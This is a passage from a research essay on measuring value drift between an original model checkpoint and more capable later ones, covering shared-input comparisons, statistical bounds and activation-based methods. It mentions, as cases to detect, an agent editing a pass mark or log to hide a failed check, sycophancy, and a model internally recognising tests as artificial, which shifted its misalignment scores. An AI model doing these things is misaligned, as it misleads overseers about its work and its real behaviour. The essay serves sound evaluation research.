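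Some studies already have a similar category. Huang let models state their decisions in free text, and two judge models could record "no clear commitment". Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of responses, so allowing for this outcome didn't make most answers unusable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had a "No Verdict" category. But these categories depend on what the model wrote, and an outgrown anchor may give a confident answer to an input it can't handle. The evaluator therefore has to assign "no verdict" based on the test results, not the anchor's answer.

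"No verdict" also has to be separate from a neutral stance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an anchor gives confused answers to 40 of 100 questions and a judge model labels them all neutral. A later checkpoint understands the questions and takes a side on 30 of those 40. If nothing else changes, the drift magnitude for neutrality is −0.30, but that fall is not evidence that the model's values have changed.

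Refusals need their own category too. Llama-3.1-8B refused to rate how justifiable homosexuality or abortion is under all 30 of the prompts Nguyen and Ahmad used. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded these cases because counting them as zero variation would have made the model look perfectly reliable. In a study of drift, though, a refusal by a model that understands the question is useful evidence, because value drift includes changes in what a model refuses.

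It would be better to record "no verdict" only when the original model fails the comprehension checks or its answers don't change when the relevant facts do. If it passes both tests but its answers are still unstable, the evaluator would record a close choice. Assigning "no verdict" for instability alone would lose many close choices, and a small change in values may show first in those. The evaluator would leave inputs with no verdict out of the direct comparison and report how many there were.

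## Comparing only on inputs that both models can handle

The most cautious way to deal with an outgrown anchor is to leave it unchanged and compare it with later checkpoints only on the shared-competence set, the inputs that both models can handle. The evaluator also reports how much of the important material that set covers. The resulting drift figure is based on real preferences from both models, but as later checkpoints improve, it covers a shrinking part of what they can do.

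### Building the shared set

The procedure has five steps:

1. For each input, write questions with known answers that test whether a model understands the choice, and tasks that test whether it can carry out each option when told to.
2. Run these checks on the anchor and the later checkpoint, with the same software and background material.
3. Keep the inputs on which both models pass.
4. Put the value question to both models on those inputs and compare their choices.
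5. Report the competence share beside the drift figure.

The checks for whether a model can handle an input must not depend on the model's answer to the value question. If a model could pass only by saying that editing a log is wrong, the shared set would contain only inputs on which both models say this, and the evaluator would find no drift.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a good check and one that a drift study should avoid. The researchers began with 2,476 multiple-choice questions and kept those that the model answered correctly unaided. They then swapped the options and dropped any question where the model still chose the old letter. Finally, they kept only questions where a user's mistaken opinion could pull the model towards a wrong answer. This last screen makes sense for studying how sycophancy works, but if an evaluator applied it to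 the anchor, the anchor would be sycophantic on every remaining question, and a later checkpoint could only match it or look better.

A model may give a single correct reply by luck, so researchers often require stronger evidence that it knows the answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a model as knowing an answer only if that answer is its most probable reply to a neutral question and comes up reliably in repeated samples. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, asks a model about a claim three times without pressure and compares its replies with what it says under pressure to lie. If the three replies conflict, the benchmark classifies the model as having "no belief" on that claim, a separate result from lying.

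The closest published match to the whole procedure, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), compares languages instead of checkpoints. It gives models the same questionnaire items in Chinese and English, and calculates the difference only where a model gave a valid number in both. It also counts the items a model could answer only in English and those it could answer only in Chinese, and tests whether the two counts differ. This separates changes in which items a model can answer from changes in its answers. However, a valid number is much weaker evidence of understanding than a comprehension check.

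*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy across training checkpoints by asking a question and then disputing the model's answer. Every checkpoint gets the same 500 questions from each dataset, but the paper excludes a question for any checkpoint whose first answer is a refusal or off-topic. Two checkpoints' sycophancy rates may therefore come from different questions. Comparing the checkpoints only on questions that both answered properly would fix this.

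### Outcomes truncated by death

The choice of inputs can affect how much drift we measure. Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs. The anchor can handle 400 of them, and the later checkpoint can handle those 400 plus 500 more. On the shared 400, the anchor chooses the safe option 90% of the time and the later checkpoint 88%. On the 500 that the anchor can't handle, the later checkpoint chooses the safe option 70% of the time.

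If the evaluator averages each model over every input it can handle, the anchor scores 90% and the later checkpoint 78%, a fall of 12 points. On the shared inputs, the fall is 2 points. The other 10 points appear because the later checkpoint's average includes 500 inputs that the anchor can't handle.

Medical statisticians call a similar problem truncation by death. In *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, Rubin (2006) describes a hypothetical trial that measures patients' quality of life after two years, by which time some have died. Patients fall into four groups according to whether they would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it. The table compares these groups with the invented inputs, with the later checkpoint corresponding to the treatment.

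| Patients who would | Share of patients | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated | Matching inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 | 400 that both models handle |
| Live only if treated | 40% | 600 | – | 500 that only the later checkpoint handles |
| Live only if untreated | 20% | – | 800 | 0 that only the anchor handles |
| Die either way | 20% | – | – | 100 that neither handles |

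The treatment raises quality of life by 200 points among patients who would live with or without it, the only group whose quality of life can be compared under both conditions. It seems to lower quality of life by 50 points when all survivors are compared, since treated survivors average 700 and untreated survivors 750. Many of the treated survivors are sicker people whom the treatment kept alive, and they lower the average.

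*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) introduced principal stratification, a general framework for sorting people by what would happen to them under each treatment. *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification* (Zhang and Rubin, 2003) applied it to truncation by death and stressed that a dead patient's quality of life is not a missing number, because there is no hidden value to recover. An undefined answer from the anchor is similar. Neither paper is about language models, so applying this work to checkpoints is an analogy.

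The evaluator has a large advantage over the medical researcher, being able to run both models on the same input and see whether each can handle it. In medicine, each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody can observe who would have survived under both. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that a randomised trial shows how many people survive under each treatment but not how many would survive under both.

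In the invented example, this advantage is large. A trial would show only that the anchor gave 360 safe answers on 400 inputs and the later checkpoint gave 702 on 900. Even if the later checkpoint handles everything the anchor does, anywhere from none to all of its 198 unsafe answers could be on the shared inputs. The share of safe answers on those inputs could therefore have risen by as much as 10 points or fallen by as much as 39.5. Imai (2008), in *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"*, proves that limits of this kind are the narrowest possible without further assumptions. Running both models on every input shows directly that the share fell by 2 points.

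These limits also assume that anyone who would survive without the treatment would also survive with it. The evaluator doesn't need the equivalent assumption, because they can count the inputs that only the anchor handles. If there are many, training has damaged a skill.

### Bounds on the change over all inputs

The evaluator may still want to know how values changed over all 900 inputs that the later checkpoint handles. Let $s$ be the competence share on those inputs, $d$ the change on the shared ones and $q$ the later checkpoint's safe rate on the rest. If $a$ is the safe rate the anchor would have had on the rest, the total change is

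$$\Delta = s\,d + (1-s)(q-a)$$

Nobody knows $a$, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the worst-case bounds:

$$s\,d - (1-s)(1-q) \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; s\,d + (1-s)\,q$$

In the example, the later checkpoint is safe on 702 of the 900 inputs (78%). If the anchor would have been safe on all 500 inputs it can't handle, its total would be 860 (95.6%), and the change would be −17.6 points. If it would have been safe on none of them, its total would stay at 360 (40%), and the change would be +38 points. Safety fell overall if the anchor would have been safe on more than 68.4% of those 500 inputs, and rose if fewer.

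The distance between the bounds is always $1-s$, the fraction of inputs that the anchor can't handle. With the same 2-point fall on shared inputs and the same 70% safe rate on the rest, the bounds widen as follows:

| Competence share | Lowest possible change | Highest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −3.4 points | +1.6 points |
| 80% | −7.6 | +12.4 |
| 44.4% (the example) | −17.6 | +38.0 |
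| 20% | −24.4 | +55.6 |
| 5% | −28.6 | +66.4 |

The anchor would have to handle more than 97% of the inputs for these bounds to prove that safety fell overall. If safety fell by 20 points on the shared inputs, 78% would be enough. Worst-case bounds can therefore confirm a large change while the anchor is still fairly capable, but they are of little use for a small one.

Testing more inputs of the same kind would hardly help. Suppose that 20 of the 400 shared inputs changed from safe to unsafe and 12 changed the other way. The 2-point fall then has a standard error of 1.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a confidence interval that extends each bound by a multiple of its standard error. At the 95% level, this interval runs from −19.8 to +40.9 points, only slightly wider than the bounds themselves, because nearly all of the uncertainty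 comes from the anchor's missing answers.

The bounds also assume that the anchor's answers exist. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes censoring, where an outcome exists but nobody recorded it, from truncation, where the outcome is undefined. The anchor's preference is undefined on the 500 inputs, so $a$ has meaning only if we imagine an anchor with the same values and more ability. If an evaluator used hints or tools to get real answers from the anchor on all 500, the total change would fall between the bounds.

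Assumptions can narrow the range. If the anchor would have been no safer on the harder inputs than on the ones it handles, then $a$ is at most 90% and the lowest possible change is −12 points, the same figure that the misleading comparison of the two averages gives. That assumption may be reasonable, but nothing in the data supports it. Medical researchers have the same difficulty, and Yang and Ding (2018), in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption*, complain that many bounds on the effect among survivors are too wide to be useful.

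Whatever the bounds are, an evaluator should also publish the later checkpoint's 70% safe rate on the other 500 inputs, because it may matter more to a release decision even though it doesn't measure drift. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (2026) makes a similar point about medicine: a treatment policy can help the patients who would survive either way and still cause deaths among others. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that it may be unclear how to use an effect on a very small group in decisions. For example, a developer couldn't do much with a 2-point fall on 5% of the inputs, even if the figure were accurate.

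### Matching on ability instead

Educational testing offers another way to compare groups of unequal ability. An exam question shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability, but from different groups, have different chances of answering it correctly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) tests for this with a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta + \gamma\,g$$

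where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $\theta$ is the person's ability and $g$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If $\gamma$ isn't zero, the question favours one group even after allowing for ability.

By analogy, $p$ could be the chance of a safe choice and $g$ could mark the later checkpoint, so that $\gamma$ would measure drift at equal ability. The evaluator would need a separate ability score for each topic or skill, and some topics on which the two models are about equally able. With only two models and one ability score for each, the later checkpoint differs from the anchor in both $\theta$ and $g$, so the regression can't separate their effects on choices.

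The exam study shows what can go wrong without that overlap, because it split students into two groups at the median ability. One question had an estimated shift of 76.61 log-odds, which would turn a negligible chance of success into near certainty. A figure this extreme probably means that the regression had almost no comparable students to work with. Comparing an anchor with a much stronger checkpoint could easily produce the same result.

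Researchers have tested language models for differential item functioning across languages rather than checkpoints. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared ten other languages with English on a mathematics test and found differential item functioning in an average of 48.3% of the questions. On MMLU, with six other languages, the average was 31.8%. Across both tests, the average shift equaled about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. If checkpoints behaved similarly, an evaluator would flag many questions and then have to work out which involved values.

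Models matched on ability can still differ in measurable ways. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores could have very different safety scores, depending on who had developed them. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in rank on one safety measure and over half on another, though some of this may come from abilities that their capability tests missed.

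For most evaluators, comparing the models on the same inputs is simpler and safer than matching by ability. Both models need to handle each input well enough, but not equally well. The later checkpoint may still notice a consideration that the anchor missed, so matching by ability could be a useful second check where enough topics overlap.

### Weaknesses of the shared set

The inputs that pass the checks are mostly easier, and often older, than the rest. If training changes values mainly on long or unfamiliar tasks, a comparison on the shared inputs will miss the change. In Li and colleagues' grading task, only the larger model opened the script and changed the pass mark. If the smaller model couldn't follow the script, the shared set would exclude the task, and the comparison would miss the misconduct.

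The drift figure is also an average over the difficulty levels in the set. *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) shows that, in medical studies, if a factor influences both survival and the outcome, the effect among those who would survive either way can vary with that factor, and the overall effect is a weighted average of these varying effects. Difficulty could play the same role here. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises tests of models' tendencies for producing a single score that depends on the mixture of situations, and for confusing tendency with capability when those situations vary in difficulty.

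The set of inputs both models handle can change between checkpoints. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) notes that in long medical studies, the group who would survive under either treatment can shift during follow-up. Similarly, if the third checkpoint loses a skill and the fourth regains it, each shares a different set of inputs with the anchor. The drift figure could then change because the inputs changed, and the round-to-round changes no longer add up to the total.

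Benchmark developers have chosen shared tasks in two ways. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests models on writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check, compares nine models' costs and working steps on the 129 tasks that all of them solved. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), which tests how fast models' data-science code runs, compares models in pairs on the tasks that both models solved. A single common set allows all the models to be compared on the same tasks, but it shrinks as models are added. Pairwise sets keep more tasks, but the tasks differ from pair to pair. For a series of checkpoints, an evaluator could use a common set to follow the trend and a separate pairwise set to compare the latest checkpoint with the anchor.

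Passing the checks is also a noisy measure of understanding. Suppose, in the 1,000-input example, that the anchor passes on 95% of the inputs it understands and, by luck, on 10% of those it doesn't, while the checks make no errors on the later checkpoint. The shared set then contains 380 inputs that the anchor understands and 50 that it doesn't. If the anchor picks the safe option on 50% of those 50 inputs and the later checkpoint does so on 70%, their overall safe-choice rates are 85.3% and 85.9%, so the real 2-point fall appears as a rise of about half a point.

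Stricter checks help but discard good data. If the anchor passes the checks on 80% of the inputs it understands and 1% of those it doesn't, the measured change is −1.7 points, which is close to the true figure but based on 325 inputs instead of 430. The discarded inputs will probably be the harder ones, which makes the remaining set even easier. The checks can also be wrong about the later checkpoint, for example if its training data included similar questions. Domingues and colleagues excluded a capability test from comparisons between training domains when a model's training overlapped with that test.

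### Whether difficulty predicts the rest

An evaluator can look for signs of drift beyond the shared set by sorting the shared inputs by difficulty. Suppose the 400 inputs in the example divide like this:

| Difficulty | Inputs | Anchor safe | Later checkpoint safe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 92% | 92% | 0 points |
| Medium | 100 | 90% | 88% | −2 |
| Hard | 100 | 86% | 80% | −6 |

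The average fall is still 2 points, but three-quarters of it comes from the hard inputs. If the change on the other 500 inputs were also −2 points, the total change would be −2. If it matched the hard group's −6, the total would be −4.2. If it continued the trend and reached −12, the total would be −7.6. All three are possible, and choosing between them requires an assumption about inputs the anchor can't handle.

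The trend may be noise. If ten of the hard inputs changed from safe to unsafe and four changed the other way, the 6-point fall has a standard error of 3.7 points. An evaluator can test the trend by using the easy and medium groups to predict the result for the hard group. A straight line through those two groups predicts −4, and the observed −6 is well within the error. But this tests the prediction only at difficulties that the anchor can still manage.

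Some evidence suggests that differences between models can persist on harder tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared how much text eight leading models processed on coding tasks. The models ranked in much the same order on 230 tasks that they all solved as on 100 that they all failed. However, a model that fails a task still uses a measurable amount of text, whereas an anchor that doesn't understand a choice has no preference to rank. Harder tasks can also contain temptations that easy ones lack, such as a pass mark that the model can edit.

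A trend by difficulty is therefore a good reason to investigate harder inputs and perhaps to extrapolate a short way. Inputs that the anchor nearly handled might help to decide how far. Yang and Ding narrowed their bounds with detailed information about survival before and after the outcome was due. An evaluator could similarly record how many checks the anchor passed on each excluded input. An input where it failed one of five checks is probably more like the shared set than one where it failed all five. This is again an analogy, and nobody seems to have tested it on checkpoints.

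### Neutral text as a fixed probe

A narrower measure avoids difficult inputs altogether. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, runs a small, fixed batch of ordinary text, unrelated to the training task, through a model during training and compares its predictions with those of a reference, which can be the original model. The measure is forward KL divergence, which conventionally averages over the reference's predictions. For $N$ positions in the text, it is

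$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{<j}) \,\|\, \pi_t(\cdot \mid x_{<j})\big)$$

where $x_{<j}$ is the text before position $j$. Neither model writes anything, so the anchor never has to judge a long solution that it can't follow, the problem that added 87 nats in the earlier example. If the text is simple enough, the anchor remains competent on it however capable the later checkpoints become. The probe is also cheap. Verma reports that a full set of internal measurements, of which this is one, adds about 9% to the cost of training.

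Verma warns that a higher figure means only "more changed", not better or worse, and recommends comparing training runs at the same step and alongside other test results. The text contains no value choices, so a model could become much more willing to falsify records while its predictions for a paragraph about gardening stay the same. The theorem that uses KL divergence to limit changes in stance doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the prompts on which the evaluator measured the divergence.

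Measures of this kind can miss large changes in ability. In one of Verma's experiments, further training cut a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45.8% to 22.2%. Yet a KL measure of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier parts of a text, was only about twice as high as in a run with no such loss. This measure differs from the neutral-text probe, but the result is a reason not to take a low reading on the probe as proof that little has changed. A sudden rise in the neutral-text figure is more useful, because the developer can see which round of training to examine with value questions.

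The choice of text also affects the drift reading, especially if developers use the probe to steer training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studied how models acquire traits, such as a fondness for owls, from training data with no obvious connection to them. Three differently worded sets of probes gave drift readings of 8.3, 8.1 and 6.7 for the same training. When the researchers used the first set to hold drift down during training, its reading fell almost to zero, but the third set still gave a reading of 1.1. A developer who trains against one set of probes should therefore measure drift with another.

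## Getting more from the original model on harder inputs

Comparing models only on shared inputs is fair, but it leaves out the hardest cases, which a developer may care about most. An evaluator can try to get the anchor to handle some of these cases by helping it understand them, combining it with a larger model, or repeating its original training on a stronger model. Another approach compares the models' internals instead of their answers. None of the experiments described below used an outgrown anchor, so applying their results to value drift is always an inference.

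### Helping the anchor understand the choice

The simplest way to help the anchor with a hard case is to split the case into steps. In the database task, the evaluator could take the anchor through the comprehension questions one at a time, then ask what the agent should do. The anchor's weights stay the same, so the answer still comes from the original model.

This assumes that the simpler version poses the same choice as the original, but splitting an input into steps can change the choice. An anchor might separately approve copying the log, correcting the copy and replacing the old file, without detecting that the three steps together hide a failure.

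The evaluator could also give the anchor more time to reason, but this doesn't give it a skill it lacks. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, tried to make a 32-billion-parameter model reason for longer by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Extending the output further did not improve accuracy, and the model often repeated the same conclusion. Showing it an example of long reasoning made its answers longer but less accurate.

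Repeated attempts are more useful when the anchor can occasionally do a task. If it reaches the failed check in 8% of runs, 1,000 runs would give the evaluator about 80 that show what it does next (invented figures). The evaluator should count all 80, whatever the anchor did. Even then, those runs may be unusual. If the anchor gets that far mostly when it has already cut corners, they would make it look less honest than it usually is.

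A plain-language explanation can help with cases that the anchor never handles unaided. The later checkpoint can handle these cases, so it is an obvious choice to write the explanation, but its wording can influence the anchor's answer. If the case involves an edit to a log, for example, "the log still contains an outdated failure" makes the edit sound like tidying up, while "the log shows that records may be missing" makes it sound like a cover-up. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a dispute from another point of view changed about a quarter of capable models' verdicts. An anchor that depends on the explanation may be even easier to sway. If its verdicts shift toward the later checkpoint's, the evaluator will underestimate the drift.

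One way to check for this is to use several independent explainers:

1. Ask the later checkpoint, models from other developers and at least one person to explain the case without recommending anything.
2. Ask each explainer separately what it would choose.
3. Give the anchor one explanation at a time, and keep only those after which it passes the comprehension checks.
4. Put the value question to the anchor and the later checkpoint after each remaining explanation.
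5. See whether the anchor's answers follow the explainers' own choices.

Here is an invented result for the database task:

| Explainer | Explainer's own choice | How often the anchor reports the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint | Edit the log | 55% |
| Model from a second developer | Edit the log | 62% |
| Model from a third developer | Report the failure | 88% |
| Human engineer | Report the failure | 91% |

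The anchor reports the failure about 31 percentage points more often when the explainer would also have reported it. On this evidence, the evaluator should record "no verdict", because the answer depends on the explainer. If the anchor's reporting rate were close to 90% with all four explainers, the evaluator could reasonably treat the answer as the anchor's own. But with only four explainers, the two that favour reporting would produce the two highest rates by chance one time in six, so the evaluator needs to check whether the pattern holds across many inputs.

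The explainers also have to be independent in practice. Models that learned from each other's outputs may share biases, which would make their agreement weak evidence. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models, which score answers during training, slightly favour text written by the model they were built from. If anchors have a similar preference, they may be especially swayed by a later checkpoint from the same family, which is a good reason to include a human explainer.

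### Adding the anchor's training to a larger model

An evaluator may instead try to give the anchor a larger model's knowledge. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, introduced a method called emulated fine-tuning. It measures how post-training changed a small model's probabilities and applies the same change to a large pretrained model:

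$$\log \tilde{\pi}(y \mid x) = \log \pi^{L}_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \Big[\log \pi^{S}_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi^{S}_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\Big] - \log Z(x)$$

Here $y$ is a possible next token, $x$ is the text so far, $L$ and $S$ mark the large and small models, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an outgrown anchor, the small tuned model would be $\pi_0$ and the small base would be the pretrained model that $\pi_0$ came from. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes proxy-tuning, which uses the same sum. Neither method trains the large model.

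The method assumes that post-training would have changed the large model's probabilities in the same way as it changed the small model's. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), which uses similar arithmetic, notes that such a sum can recover the intended model exactly if the required change is linear in the models' raw scores, but not otherwise.

Mitchell and colleagues tested three model families on everyday requests and factual questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. Combining a small model's post-training with a large base model gave nearly 70% of a large tuned model's gain in factual accuracy over a small one. Helpfulness improved less and depended more on the size of the post-trained model. The helpfulness result counts against the assumption, because it suggests that a large model learns something from post-training that a small one doesn't.

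Liu and colleagues applied the post-training of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model to the 70-billion-parameter base:

| Test | 70B base | 7B chat model alone | Combination | 70B chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic responses (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
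| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

The combination reportedly closed 88.1% of the gap between the large base and the large chat model, averaged over the five tests, but the small chat model would close about 76% on its own. Much of the success therefore comes from behaviour that the small model already had, which an evaluator could have measured directly in the anchor. On mathematics, the hardest of these tests for the small model, the combination closed only 53% of the gap. In a separate experiment on programming, it beat the small code model in just one of four comparisons.

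Later work follows the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to guide a 32-billion-parameter base model without such training. Average performance on six tests rose by 21.5% relative to the large model alone, closing 30% of the gap to a fully trained model of the same size. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the combination scored 19.2%, hardly better than the small model's 18.8% and far below the fully trained model's 35.0%.

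*RAST* (2025) similarly transfers the effect of reinforcement learning from a small model to a large one. Proxy-tuning originally required both models to divide text into the same tokens, which could rule out a newer base. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by working with bytes instead. It applied the post-training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently beat both the Llama base and the small tuned model.

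#### Whether the difference means anything on hard inputs

These results don't establish whether the small model's change in probabilities is meaningful on inputs it can't understand. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of reinforcement learning, training affects behaviour on a new input only through that input's similarity to the training inputs. If there is no similarity, the behaviour never changes. If the same held for the small model, the term in brackets would be zero and the combination would give the large base's answer, which an evaluator could easily mistake for the anchor's.

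One advantage of subtracting the small base is that it cancels habits the anchor shares with its base, such as picking option A 95% of the time. But a habit that the anchor learned in post-training, such as favouring the word "report", stays in the difference and looks like a value.

The combination can also pass a test that the anchor would fail. Suppose the small base reports the failed check 80% of the time and the anchor reports it 90% of the time. Post-training has then raised the odds of reporting from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. If the large base reports 60% of the time, the same factor raises its odds from 1.5 to 3.375, so the combination reports 77% of the time.

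Now suppose the facts change so that the recorded failure is a mistake and editing the log is the honest choice. The large base detects this and reports only 20% of the time. The anchor doesn't detect it, so its post-training still multiplies the odds of reporting by 2.25, and the combination reports 36% of the time. The combination's answer has changed with the facts, as a competent model's should, but only because the large base's answer changed. The evaluator should therefore apply the tests for undefined answers to the anchor and its base separately, and check whether the factor of 2.25 changes.

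Very unlikely tokens can also cause problems by producing huge ratios. If two models give a nonsensical token probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, though neither is likely to produce it. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the large base's adjustment for tokens to which the small tuned model gave a low probability. A mild filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stronger filters raised them to about 0.35.

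Combining models makes most sense when the anchor passes the comprehension checks and lacks only the skill to carry out the options. The large base model can then supply that skill while the anchor's post-training influences the choice. However, some of the combined model's preferences still come from the large base model.

### Repeating the original post-training on a stronger base

A developer that kept its original demonstrations and human ratings could use them, with the same settings, to train a more capable pretrained model. The result could understand inputs that the anchor can't, but it would be a new model, so it can stand in for the anchor only if the human data, rather than the pretrained model, determines the values.

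Experiments with reward models show that the choice of pretrained model also affects values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and settings. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma version to words about relationships, such as "friends".

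With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In a second dataset, about 100,000 pairs seemed enough to remove most of it. But a Qwen-based reward model still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. An outside team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a training method designed to preserve more of the original model.

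These experiments tested reward models, which only score text, on one-word answers, so we can't assume complete assistants would differ by the same amount. But Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models gave to words before any reward training, which suggests the split isn't limited to reward models.

Before using a rebuilt model, the developer should compare it with the anchor on inputs that both can handle. If they disagree there, the rebuilt model is a poor guide to what the anchor would favour elsewhere. Agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because the original data may contain nothing like the harder inputs. For example, people who rated short answers from an early model never judged how an agent should behave hours into a database migration. On such inputs, the rebuilt model's behaviour would depend on how its own pretraining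 leads it to generalise.

Repeating the recipe several times would also help. In an invented example, the anchor refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests. Repeats on the original base with new random seeds refuse between 88% and 92%, and repeats on three stronger bases refuse 81%, 90% and 95%. A later checkpoint that refuses 84% differs from the anchor by more than random variation in training would explain. But changing the base can shift the refusal rate by more than 6 points, so a 6-point gap between the checkpoint and a single rebuilt model wouldn't be enough to show drift.

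#### Does post-training affect newer models in the same way?

Repeating the recipe would be safer if post-training had the same effect on every base. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that the effect of post-training has changed. They assembled records of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and measured how well language models predicted each response. They then compared each pretrained model with its post-trained versions.

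Post-training made predictions worse in almost every comparison. The average effect size (Cohen's $d$, the difference divided by the typical spread) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These are small effects by the usual standards, but they grew across generations of Qwen:

| Generation | Loss of human-likeness from instruction training ($d$) |
|---|---|
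| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Over the same period, the pretrained models became better at predicting people. The loss may be growing because post-training affects newer bases differently, or because Qwen's developers changed their post-training. Binz and colleagues point to ongoing developments in post-training. The study tests each base only with its own generation's post-training, so it doesn't show what Qwen2's post-training would do to Qwen3.5's base.

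To find out, a developer would have to train both the old and new bases with both the old and new recipes. If the old recipe had a small effect on both bases, the newer recipe would be the likely cause. If the old recipe had a much larger effect on the new base, reusing it would be a poor way to preserve the anchor's behaviour. Nobody seems to have done this experiment for values.

Human-likeness is also different from having the right values. A model that stops copying people's reasoning errors becomes less human-like, which its developer may welcome. Further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like, either. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in earlier experiments, predicted people better than its base model did on new tasks, with an average effect of 0.28. This suggests that the content of the training data matters a great deal, and gives some support for keeping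 the original human data. But Centaur, unlike most assistants, was trained directly to predict people.

### Comparing internal activations instead of answers

Each layer of a model produces lists of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. Researchers can compare activations across checkpoints without asking the models to choose anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes such a comparison between an early post-training snapshot and the final model.

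Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many "features" that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content. Its researchers trained it on the middle layer of one snapshot, checked that it worked about equally well on others, and then measured which features had become more active by the end of training.

On tests for misaligned behaviour, the ten features that had increased most included several related to fake or fictional content. One that responds to fake or suspicious content ranked first in two of the four tests, third in another and fifth in the last. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal representation of being in an artificial situation had grown stronger. When the researchers suppressed related activity, the model misbehaved more in some tests, though never more than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. The internal change therefore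 affected the scores but explained only part of the improvement over earlier models.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used a simpler method. The researchers ran 10,000 random pieces of web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the differences in middle-layer activations over the first five tokens. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When the researchers added the average difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model promoted high-growth stocks instead.

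An AI agent that could see these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. This method is attractive when later checkpoints have outgrown the original model, because the original can still process random web text. But the clear traces probably come from overfitting to narrow data, and mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed them. The researchers warn that models fine-tuned this narrowly may not represent broader post-training.

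Anthropic's results support that warning. Claude's features changed little on ordinary documents but changed clearly on tests for misaligned behaviour. An evaluator who looked only at ordinary documents would have missed that the model increasingly represented situations as possibly artificial.

Both methods need closely related models, because subtracting activations makes sense only if each number plays a similar role in both models. If the 500th number responds to fraud in one model and to French in the other, the difference means nothing. Checkpoints from the same pretrained model usually keep much of the same internal arrangement, but separately pretrained models may differ in arrangement and even in the number of activations. These methods therefore suit an anchor and its own later checkpoints, provided the developer keeps checking that features still match after many rounds. They would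 not work directly between the anchor and a rebuilt model with a stronger base.

Researchers can also look for differences in the models' output scores. Anthropic exaggerated the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier model with

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

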